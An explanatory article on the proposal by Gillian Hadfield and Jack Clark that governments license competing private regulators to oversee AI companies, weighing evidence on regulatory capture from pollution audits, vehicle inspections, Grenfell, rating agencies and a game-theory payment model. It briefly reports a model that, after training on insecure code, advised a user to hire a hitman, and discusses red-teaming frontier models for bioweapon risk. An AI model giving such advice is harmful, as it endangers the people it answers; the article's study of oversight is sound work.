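# Regulatory markets for AI: licensed private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies

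## What are regulatory markets, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A regulatory market is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence in which AI companies buy regulation from private bodies licensed by the government. The government decides what result it wants, for example that a chatbot gives a would-be terrorist no more help with a bioweapon than existing tools do. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or non-profit, to work out what companies must do to achieve that result, and every company must hire one of them. A private regulator whose clients fail to achieve the result can lose its licence.

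Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, developed the general idea of regulatory markets. She adapted it to AI with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue for it by pointing to what they think existing methods of regulation cannot do, but they propose it as an addition to those methods and say it will not suit every case.

### The older ways of regulating

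In command-and-control regulation, the traditional form, government writes specific rules about behaviour, technology or procedure and punishes anyone who breaks them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives an AI example from China. Under a technical standard there, developers of generative AI must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and may refuse at most 5 per cent of the second.

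Under self-regulation, companies or their associations set their own rules. An AI developer does this when it decides what counts as a harmful answer, trains its chatbot to avoid such answers, and has a "red team" try to provoke them. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) expect self-regulation to play a large part in AI, but object that it lacks political accountability. Companies often regulate themselves to head off legislation, so politics does influence them, but no public body formally oversees their decisions.

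Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. For example, a government could require makers of self-driving cars to keep accident rates below those of human drivers, without specifying the sensors or software. In a regulatory market, the government still sets the result, but a private regulator, instead of the carmaker, works out the method.

Most Western AI rules so far belong to a fourth type, management-based regulation, in which a company assesses its own risks and writes its own plan for handling them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, enacted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management system. Hadfield and Clark classify the Act as management-based, but Hadfield (2026), writing alone in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, classifies the same requirement as command-and-control.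 The label matters less than who decides how much risk is too much, and the Act mostly leaves that open.

### The technical deficit

Hadfield and Clark see two gaps in these arrangements. One, which they call the technical deficit, is that governments cannot write, and keep up to date, detailed rules that tell AI developers what their systems must do. Canada's toy regulations have this kind of detail. A plush toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI rules, by contrast, call for systems that are "fair" or "robust". Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

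This is partly because AI companies hold the relevant knowledge. Hadfield contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which a regulator can buy, take apart and test using publicly available knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. Patents also require inventors to publish how their technology works. But trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements cover the most advanced AI models, and in 2025 Hadfield put the cost of training one at tens of millions of dollars, too much for a university to build its own for experiments.

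Outsiders can still test a model by sending it prompts, but this gives them limited information. For example, to check whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm, a tester can pose as a distressed user and read the replies. But the tester cannot find out how often real users send such messages, or which training and filtering steps shaped the replies. It is also hard to tell whether the company has changed the model since the test.

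Even with better access, regulators would lack an established science of AI evaluation. A drug company knows which risks to look for and how to run the statistics on a clinical trial, but red-teaming methods for AI are largely improvised and change with every generation of models. Hadfield mentions an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Little in that training data would have led a regulator to test for marital advice. The same difficulty affected President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government but did not say which tests to run. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

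It is unclear how much of this supports private regulators in particular. The Chinese standard counts against the simplest version of the argument because it shows that a state body can write precise numerical requirements quickly. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody yet knows how those requirements affect the quality and cost of the systems. That seems right, so the problem is more specifically that governments don't know which numbers are worth requiring. Secrecy is partly a matter of law. A government can order companies to disclose what they know, and Hadfield herself proposes that it should. A private regulator would also start without inside access to the companies.

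The proposal relies heavily on a claim about money and talent. Clark and Hadfield point out that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The foundation says it supplied 83 per cent of all funding for computer science research that year. They argue that if companies had to buy regulation, investors would fund firms that invent tools for testing and controlling AI, and engineers would leave AI laboratories to start them. Hadfield and Clark add that the public sector is not good at this kind of invention, but they offer little evidence for this. The spending figures show that private money goes into building AI, but they are weak evidence that it would also go into checking AI.

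### The democratic deficit

Governments know they lack the technical detail, and most have looked to private standards bodies to supply it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask European standards organisations to write "harmonised standards", and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Work on these standards began in May 2023, and in 2025 Hadfield and Clark expected it to finish in 2026. Britain and the United States also look to industry standards, but they encourage companies to follow them instead of requiring it.

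Hadfield and Clark call this a false hope. Their first reason is that the standards do not contain the missing detail. Their example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI co-published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a global network of national standards bodies. Businesses that follow it adopt objectives such as fairness, assess their systems' effects against those objectives, and keep records. Each business picks its own objectives and decides what meeting them involves.

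Hadfield and Clark's larger complaint is about a democratic deficit: companies and industry bodies that do not answer to the public are left to make value-laden choices about AI. Industry experts, mostly engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards, staff ISO's technical committees. Reading the standards also costs money. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share copies. (The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that standards which EU law treats as proof of compliance must be free to read.) Cheaper documents and more open committees would not satisfy Hadfield and Clark, because they object to governments handing over political questions at all.

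They use steam boilers as an example. In the early nineteenth century, boilers on riverboats sometimes exploded and killed people. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for designing, building and maintaining them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so nobody needed to vote on the goal, and engineers could work out how to meet it.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a November 2021 technical report on bias in AI systems, traces bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions, then sets out statistical measures of bias and methods for treating the "unwanted" kind. But people disagree about which bias is unwanted. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination. They use legal concepts such as disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group, and they ultimately answer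 to democratic institutions. A committee of engineers has no comparable standing to choose between rival ideas of equal treatment.

The two deficits reinforce each other. Because governments cannot write the technical rules, they leave the job to industry, which also makes the value judgements those rules involve.

The boiler contrast works well for bias but less well for some other risks. Almost nobody wants an AI model to help terrorists make a toxin, so that case looks more like the boiler. People disagree instead about how much risk to accept and how to measure it. Hadfield later defined the democratic deficit as private actors deciding the acceptable level of risk, which fits such cases better.

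A regulatory market closes the democratic deficit only if the government makes the choice it has so far avoided. For hiring software, the government would have to choose one of the competing measures of bias and set a threshold, or state a principle, such as that the software must not produce effects a court would find discriminatory. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model cannot create political will.

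### How the proposal developed

Hadfield was working on markets for law long before the AI proposal. In her 2001 article *Privatizing Commercial Law*, she asked whether competing private legal regimes could govern dealings between corporations at lower cost. She limited the idea to settings where the aim was to make business relationships productive and fairness between the parties was not a concern. The AI proposal has no such limit, and it needs a government to oversee the private regulators in a way that the older idea did not.

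Hadfield developed the general model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. The book takes up Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, which described how new communications technology let business spread around the globe, and turns to the legal infrastructure that supports this global business. By legal infrastructure, Hadfield means the institutions and processes that produce rules and put them into effect, as distinct from the rules themselves. For example, a law that sets a maximum error rate for a medical AI system is a substantive rule, while the arrangements that determine who writes such rules and who checks compliance are infrastructure.

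Chapter 10 of Hadfield's book is titled "Markets for rules". A notice from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE) summarises the central idea: private providers compete to supply legal infrastructure, and government moves back to "superregulation" of those providers. The book's examples run from ancient Athens and medieval Iceland to the California Gold Rush and Silicon Valley.

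The proposal also has a working example in legal services in England and Wales. A reader commenting on Nintil's *comments on rules for a flat world gillian hadfield* (2017) pointed to the book's passage on the nine approved regulators there, and could find no other existing private system of this kind in the book. Clark and Hadfield later explained that a 2007 law created the Legal Services Board, which approves and supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers but does not regulate lawyers itself. Lawyers pay those bodies' fees.

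According to a 2017 review in Leiter Reports, Hadfield's book assumes that markets will generally outperform government. The review also quotes Hadfield's warning that weak oversight of private regulators, as of private prisons or highways, "could quickly gobble up the potential benefits". *Superregulation*, a conference paper by Hadfield from the same year, describes the simplest version of the model, in which private regulators compete for clients and government approves them based on how well they meet its targets.

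Clark and Hadfield applied the idea to AI in a preprint dated December 2019. They wanted regulation that was as sophisticated as the systems it oversaw, not controlled by industry alone, and able to work across borders. Their example was the commercial drone. Slightly altering a picture can make an image-recognition model label a panda a gibbon, and private regulators would compete to find ways to protect drones from such attacks.

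The second version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), added the names of the two deficits and the discussions of boilers and the ISO report on bias. It also argued that talk of AI's "harms" understates the difficulty, because AI disrupts existing regulation. Rules for approving medical devices, for example, were written without AI in mind.

The law journal *Jurimetrics* published a heavily revised version in its Winter 2026 issue. The EU AI Act had passed by then. Hadfield and Clark added an account of Chinese regulation and a new worked example, red-teaming the most advanced models for bioweapon risk. They also toned down one claim. In 2023 they had written that most AI systems were too complex for politicians, bureaucrats and judges to understand. In the published article, they wrote only that such systems are very hard to control with conventional legal tools.

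Hadfield wrote the most recent statement of the proposal alone in 2025, as a Perspective (a short opinion article) for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The text she posted in February 2026 is headed "Forthcoming PNAS". In it, she treats regulatory markets as one of three additions to legal infrastructure, along with a government register of frontier AI models and a system for registering and identifying AI agents (programs that act on their own). She now calls private regulators "regulatory service providers".

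Hadfield and Clark have both had ties to companies that their scheme would regulate. In the 2019 preprint, Clark listed OpenAI as his affiliation, and Hadfield listed it alongside the University of Toronto and two research centres. The author's note to an essay she published that year describes her as a senior policy advisor at OpenAI. She still listed the company in 2023 but no longer does; in the *Jurimetrics* article, her affiliations are Johns Hopkins and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Clark has listed Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic would have to hire a private regulator under the plan. Hadfield and Clark also suggested in the preprint that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could leave to form a start-up that acted as a private regulator. It would prove its tools to governments and sell them to AI companies, which would be required by law to hire a regulator.

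## How would a regulatory market for AI work?

A government would have to pass a law to give private regulators authority. Clark and Hadfield worked out what that law would need to do in one narrow case, commercial drones that rely on AI models. The law would put a public body in charge, set the required outcomes or let that body set them, empower the body to license and supervise private regulators, and require drone companies to hire one. It would probably also have to override other regulations on the same companies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could take charge, but Clark and Hadfield leaned towards a new body because the FAA had supervised Boeing poorly before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

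They also sketched a way to start without legislation. Drone companies would form a consortium, write the criteria themselves and authorise the first private regulators. A public agency would take over this role once the scheme had been shown to work.

### From outcomes to licences

The government first states the outcomes it wants, as thresholds or principles. For banks that use AI, a threshold could be a minimum level of consumer access to credit, and a principle could be that transactions must be traceable. For chatbots, the government could cap the probability of a false answer.

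The government uses these outcomes to decide which private regulators get a licence. AI companies do not have to prove to the government that they meet the outcomes. If the government set a cap on false answers, for example, a private regulator would have to show that its methods keep its clients' chatbots below it.

A private regulator would apply for a licence in each jurisdiction where it wants to work. In the drone example, its evidence could include case studies, performance audits and figures on how often attacks on its clients' drones succeed. A new regulator would have no clients and therefore no such figures, so the government would at first have to judge its method directly. Clark and Hadfield expect early licences to be narrow, perhaps covering one class of AI model in one kind of drone. To enter a bigger market, a regulator would then have to persuade the government that its methods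 work more widely.

### What the private regulator does

Every company covered by the law must sign a contract with a licensed private regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator gets its authority partly from this contract and partly from the government, which authorises it to impose requirements and collect fines. Clark and Hadfield would also let it order audits and revoke a company's permission to operate.

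A private regulator's main job is to turn the outcomes the government requires into technical and organisational requirements. It could do this in the usual way, by writing rules, inspecting companies and punishing violations. But Hadfield and Clark mostly hope for new regulatory technology, meaning the tools and procedures, from software to staff processes, that a regulator uses to check or shape what companies do. A private regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might require access to the data the cars produce and use machine learning to spot driving that makes accidents more likely. It could then ask the manufacturer for a risk assessment or, if it had the technical means, change the car's algorithms itself. A private regulator of drones might keep a secret collection of attacks and test each client's model against them.

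A company that meets its private regulator's requirements is in "good standing" with it. Hadfield proposes that this also count as good standing with the government. The company would not have to prove its compliance again to a public agency, and the government would penalise companies that failed to hire a private regulator or lost their good standing. If the private regulator's requirements are too weak, a client can follow all of them, remain in good standing and still fall short of what the government wanted. It is less clear how good standing would affect a lawsuit by someone the AI system had harmed. Hadfield and Clark say only that the model needs new approaches to legal liability.

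The government therefore has to keep checking results after it grants a licence. It could track accident rates for self-driving cars to see whether the cars of one private regulator's clients crash too often. In banking, it could check random samples of transactions from a private regulator's clients for money laundering. For drones, it could hire people to attack the systems. If a private regulator fails these tests, the government may suspend its licence, revoke it or attach conditions to it.

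Hadfield argues that even if governments can't write good rules for AI, they could supervise the private regulators that do, because it is easier to judge performance than to know how to achieve it. For example, an official can count crashes without knowing how to program a self-driving car. The government could also make data-sharing a condition of the licence. She accepts that it would still need technical staff, though perhaps fewer or with different skills.

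### What private regulators compete on

Hadfield and Clark expect companies to choose between private regulators on cost and efficiency. Companies would pay for meeting a regulator's requirements as well as for its fee. For example, training a drone's AI model to resist attacks takes a lot of computing, and it can make the drone worse at its ordinary work. A private regulator could attract clients from its rivals by finding a training method that uses less computing or does less damage to performance.

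Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators do *not* compete on quality, meaning how well they achieve public goals. Every licensed regulator has to achieve the outcomes the government sets, so a company should not be able to shop around for one that achieves less.

But competition produces this result only if the government measures outcomes well and acts on what it finds. A private regulator can then safely cut costs only by finding better methods. Otherwise, it can cut costs by asking less of its clients, who have little reason to complain. Hadfield writes that the integrity of the model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators.

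How precisely the government defines an outcome also matters. A maximum accident rate leaves little room for interpretation, but one of Hadfield and Clark's suggested principles for self-driving cars is "maintaining public confidence in road safety". Two private regulators could interpret that very differently, and a car company would probably prefer the less demanding interpretation. Competition on quality would then return unless the government clarified what it meant.

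Competition could also raise quality. In the drone example, Clark and Hadfield suggest that private regulators could publish evidence that they are safer than their rivals, and that the government could reward improvements with temporary exclusive access to part of the market. The reward would encourage regulators to do better than the minimum, but it would suspend competition for clients in that part of the market.

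### Why use a market at all?

Hadfield and Clark want governments to license several competing private regulators, rather than license only one or run the whole scheme themselves, because they think AI regulation needs inventions that do not yet exist, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. They think too little work goes into such tools, and cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety.

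If AI companies had to buy regulation, venture capitalists could fund several private regulators with different methods, without anyone having to know in advance which would work. Non-profit regulators could combine fees with donations, as many hospitals and universities do.

Finance offers some evidence that legal duties can attract this kind of investment. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments greatly increased the reporting and compliance requirements on banks. Banks needed automated ways to run stress tests, assess risks and report derivatives trades, and private suppliers built most of the tools. This is better evidence for the proposal than figures on companies' spending on AI research, because new regulation created a market for regulatory technology.

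However, those suppliers helped banks obey rules that governments had written. A government could also buy regulatory technology from private firms and still write the rules itself, and some experiments with such tools for financial supervisors had begun by 2021. So the history of finance is clearer evidence for having private firms build regulatory tools than for having them act as regulators.

Hadfield would presumably reply that the two jobs are hard to separate in AI. She argues that working out what companies must do to achieve an outcome is a large research problem. That seems right where nobody yet knows which tests predict harm, but it is less persuasive where a good test already exists, because the government could simply require it.

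Another reason Clark and Hadfield give for preferring private firms is access to data. Companies may hesitate to share data with a government that could misuse it, but they already share data with other businesses under contracts and intellectual property law. A private regulator might therefore be able to monitor a company's systems more closely than a public agency.

Hadfield and Clark also think a market would help people notice where AI has made existing regulation out of date. For example, some medical devices contain software that keeps learning after the device goes into service, so regulators' earlier tests may no longer describe how it behaves. Staff at device companies are likely to see this early. At present they can tell the regulator, but it has reason to be wary of lobbying. In a regulatory market, they could leave their company and sell a solution.

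### Example: testing models for bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is the risk of someone using a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, to help make a biological weapon. They chose it partly because AI companies already pay outside firms for red-teaming, so there was some demand for the service before any law required it.

The government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming firms and the deadline by which every developer of frontier models, open or closed, must have a paid contract with a licensed firm. Investors can then expect the firms to have customers, and the firms have time to raise money and hire staff.

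Next, the government sets up an expert group to act as the licensing agency. Because the science is young, the group starts with a general principle instead of a numerical threshold. A firm's testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make it more useful to non-state actors trying to produce toxins on a list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control. The experts decide what counts as "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art", and they can advise firms that are thinking of applying.

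The group then judges the first applications on the material the firms submit. It keeps reviewing the licensed firms' systems and performance, perhaps quite often at first. As it learns more, it adds requirements or replaces parts of the principle with specific metrics.

Starting with a principle avoids setting a threshold on the first day, when any choice would be close to a guess. But firms would not know exactly what could lead to the loss of their licence. The experts would also be deciding how much risk is acceptable, the kind of choice that Hadfield and Clark want democratic governments to make. A public licensing agency is more accountable than an AI company's executives, but elected politicians would have decided only the wording of the principle.

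The example also shows a limit to Hadfield's argument that governments can judge results without understanding methods. Officials can measure car safety by counting crashes, but they can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether a model was tested properly. The expert group would have to judge the tests themselves, which would require much of the knowledge that governments lack. Having several licensed firms would help somewhat, because the group could ask two of them to test the same model. If only one found a way to get dangerous help from it, the group would have reason to look again at the other's methods.

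### Example: facial recognition in three countries

The model is also meant to help companies that sell AI in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine a global market in which seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works similarly well for different demographic groups. Regulators 1, 2 and 3 audit a system's training data to see whether it represents the population. Regulators 4, 5 and 6 run statistical tests on samples of the system's output after it goes into use. Regulator 7 asks jury-like panels to decide whether test cases show fair treatment.

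Each country licenses only the private regulators whose methods it trusts. Country A licenses all seven. Country B doubts the human panels, so it licenses 1 to 6. Country C does not believe that checking training data is enough, and it licenses 4 to 7. A facial recognition company's choice of private regulator then determines where it can sell:

| Private regulator | Method | Countries the company can enter |
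|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits of training data | A and B |
| 4 | Statistical tests of the system in use | A, B and C |
| 7 | Panels of human reviewers | A and C |

A company that hires Regulator 7 can stay out of Country B, or it can hire Regulator 6 as well if sales there would justify the cost. The countries may still set different demographic targets, so a client of Regulator 4 might have to meet three sets of targets, but it would deal with one private regulator and one method of testing.

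Hadfield and Clark think countries could get much of the benefit of common international rules without a treaty if each licensed the private regulators that met its own requirements. The countries would not have to agree on what is fair or how to test for it, and each could change its mind later. Hadfield and Clark think this matters especially for the United States and China, which are unlikely to agree on detailed AI standards.

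The saving depends on overlap between the countries' lists. If each government licensed only domestic regulators, AI companies would need a separate private regulator in every country, much as they now face separate public ones. Hadfield and Clark expect some commercial pressure towards overlap. For example, the client of Regulator 7 might lobby Country B to accept human panels. A country with unusual requirements might also have to pay more for private regulation or do the work itself.

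Poorer countries could save money by relying on checks that richer ones had already made. But Clark and Hadfield warn that if too many governments relied on others, there would be too little oversight overall.

Medical device regulation provides a partial precedent. In 1992, regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, the European Union and Japan began working with industry on a uniform regulatory model. The effort never produced uniform practice, and the group disbanded in 2011. Its successor tried the more modest Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which a manufacturer pays one approved private auditor to check it against the standards of every participating country where it sells. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when there were 14 auditors.

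That growth suggests that manufacturers value a single audit, but it does not show that the audits made devices safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to tell. The programme also involved more cooperation than the facial recognition example, because participating governments had to agree to accept the same audit report, and many relied on the same ISO quality standard. The auditors applied standards that governments had chosen, whereas private regulators would design their own requirements.

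### How the model differs from FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers in the United States, shows that a government can give a private body regulatory power. FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that writes rules for its member brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. FINRA Rule 3110, for example, requires firms to have systems for supervising their staff, and FINRA takes action against firms whose systems fall short. Expulsion puts a firm out of the market, so good standing with FINRA matters to a brokerage firm much as good standing with a private regulator would matter to an AI company.

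The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, oversees FINRA. According to FINRA (2026), its board authorises each proposed rule and then files it with the SEC, which invites public comment. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists a November 2026 change to a rule on extreme price movements that took effect as soon as FINRA filed it, so Hadfield slightly overstates the SEC's role in writing that it must approve any rule FINRA adopts. FINRA also says, in a notice titled *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, that it enforces federal securities laws as well as its own rules, whereas Hadfield describes enforcing securities law as the SEC's job.

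One important difference from a regulatory market is that FINRA has no competitors, although the 1938 law behind the system allowed for more than one such body. A brokerage firm that finds FINRA's methods wasteful can't switch to another regulator, so FINRA has less reason to look for better ones. The SEC would also find it hard to close FINRA down, because no other body is ready to replace it. Hadfield wants several private regulators partly so that a government can credibly threaten to revoke a licence.

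The other difference is what the government checks. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and oversees how it governs itself and enforces them. It does not set a measurable outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraud against customers, and make FINRA's authority depend on achieving it. FINRA could therefore follow every required procedure without anyone checking whether its rules work. FINRA's members are also the firms it regulates, whereas Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to be independent of the firms they oversee.

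FINRA may have lost some of the advantages of being private, too. Birdthistle and Henderson (2012), in *Becoming the Fifth Branch*, argue that self-regulatory organisations in finance increasingly act like parts of the government. They attribute this partly to scandals, each of which pushes the organisations closer to government, and they do not move back afterwards. Private regulators of AI could face the same pressure. Hadfield and Clark expect that after a serious accident, legislators might dictate detailed requirements themselves, and AI companies that saw this coming might be less willing to cooperate with a private regulator.

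## Would private regulators that compete for clients be strict enough?

Because AI companies would choose and pay their own private regulators, a strict regulator would risk losing clients to a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might try to win AI companies' business by helping them cheat on the government's goals. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public.

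Hadfield replies that leniency can be profitable only up to a point, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its clients. Rivals would also have a reason to report a regulator that was cheating. And the government would have fewer organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark suggest perhaps five or ten private regulators, instead of 1,000 AI companies.

She adds that companies capture public regulators too. Politicians need campaign money, officials move to jobs in industry, and agencies often lack the expertise to question what companies tell them. Private regulators could use their fees to hire experts. She concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may well be less likely. She gives no figures for this comparison, but economists have studied several markets in which people choose and pay their own inspectors.

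### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But the board thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

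*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the board on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these "backchecks" most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

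Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new arrangements cut false reports by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

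Auditors faced the threat of losing certification throughout, but it did not keep them honest when nobody checked their work. The harder question for Hadfield's proposal is whether checks would be enough if companies could still choose their regulator. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers made all their changes at once. Duflo and colleagues doubt that checks would be enough, since an auditor known for leniency would still find it easier to get hired again.

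### Vehicle testing in New York and Chile

In New York State, licensed private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. Garages can attract drivers by passing their cars, but not by charging less, because the state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage that passes a car may also keep the owner's repair business, which was worth over $2,200 a year for one popular model.

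In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, this means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. Competition had a stronger effect on new garages, which had few regular customers. It had no effect on facilities that tested only their owners' fleets, which had no customers to lose.

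These garages could lose their licences. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every facility. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, partly in response to consumer complaints. Competition still made garages more lenient, which is a problem for Hadfield's argument that fear of losing a licence would keep private regulators strict. Manipulation seems to have been common in emissions testing generally. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

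The New York figure may understate the effect of competition, because most garages there already had rivals. Chile offers a better test because about half of its local inspection markets had only one firm, and the government sometimes licensed another. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied over 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a competitor entered, the pass rate for emissions tests at existing firms rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so they rejected half as many polluting cars. The effect was strongest where the existing firm had been a monopoly. Firms became more lenient at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 per cent.

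Hadfield could object that New York and Chile fixed prices, whereas private regulators of AI could compete by finding cheaper ways to do the job. But auditors in Gujarat could set their own prices, and they competed by charging less than a proper audit cost.

Barahona and colleagues recommend that firms compete for the right to be the only inspector in an area, instead of competing for drivers. The government could still replace the winner at the next tender. For AI, this would give up the variety of methods that Hadfield and Clark want from a market. As an alternative, Barahona and colleagues suggest having several firms but assigning each driver to one. Drivers could switch only by paying a tax or trading places with another driver.

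### Building inspectors, rating agencies and Boeing

Building control in England resembles a regulatory market more closely in that the law often states a result and leaves the method open. For example, a building's outer walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. Since the 1980s, developers have been able to hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the local council to check their plans and work, so inspectors have competed with one another and with councils.

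In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that approved inspectors' interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public. It criticised the National House Building Council, a large private provider of building control, for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings. The Inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control.

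However, the local council's own building control department, not a private inspector, approved the work on Grenfell Tower, and the Inquiry held the department partly responsible for the state of the building. The Inquiry also thought that competing with private inspectors gave councils a similar conflict of interest. The case is therefore evidence against competition for clients, but it doesn't show that public inspectors are reliable.

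Hadfield and Clark themselves offer two warnings. One is the credit rating agencies, private firms that assess how likely borrowers are to repay. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid for their own ratings, while financial regulations have required banks and other investors to rely on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later fell to junk status. A 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods, and courts protected the agencies from lawsuits by treating ratings as opinions.

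Clark and Hadfield point out that two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominate the credit rating market, and that so many regulations depend on their ratings that the government can't credibly threaten to ban them. They also cite evidence that competition can reward leniency. After errors damaged S&P's reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

Clark and Hadfield also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Before the crashes, the FAA had let Boeing manage the staff who certified its aircraft on the agency's behalf. Clark and Hadfield think an independent private regulator would have done better, because its staff would not have taken orders from Boeing managers who wanted the plane approved quickly. But independence would not have fixed the FAA's own supervision. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work at manufacturers,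 but reviewed the work of only nine in 2014. A government investigation in 2012 had confirmed complaints that FAA managers were overruling staff who tried to hold Boeing accountable.

Hadfield and Clark conclude that regulatory markets need well-funded government oversight. Neither case tests a market with such oversight, but both are evidence about how likely governments are to provide it. Even when Congress created an office after the 2008 financial crisis to review the rating agencies every year, it gave the office no power of its own to bring enforcement actions.

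Boeing and Grenfell support Hadfield's point that public regulators fail too. But the most direct comparison suggests that private inspectors are more lenient. California state officials failed cars more than twice as often as private firms did, according to a 1998 study by Thomas Hubbard that Barahona and colleagues cite. Hadfield's claim that capture is probably no more likely with private regulators seems too optimistic wherever clients choose the regulator and the government finds leniency hard to detect.

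### A model of how to pay private regulators

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to ask how a government could encourage private regulators to invest in good tests. In their model, AI companies race to bring a new system to market. Companies that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster that would wipe out their gains. In the main example, these companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

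Each private regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality, and high quality costs one unit more. A high-quality regulator has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, which it then slows to half the speed of a safe one. A low-quality regulator never catches unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they have and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if their regulator is high-quality.

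The government can pay regulators in two ways. A "bounty incentive" pays them only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" pays them by default, but the government takes the money back if they miss unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's average profit per company is:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant, high-quality regulator | Vigilant, low-quality regulator |
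|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the main result. Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator's clients behave safely because they fear being caught, so the regulator catches no one and earns nothing. It still bears the cost of good tests, so it does better by becoming low-quality, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while the low-quality one loses it. In general, the payment must be larger than the extra cost of being high-quality.

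The other rows show why vigilant incentives don't work perfectly. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, the regulator can save money by dropping its tests. If companies are always unsafe, even a good regulator misses too many of them to cover its costs.

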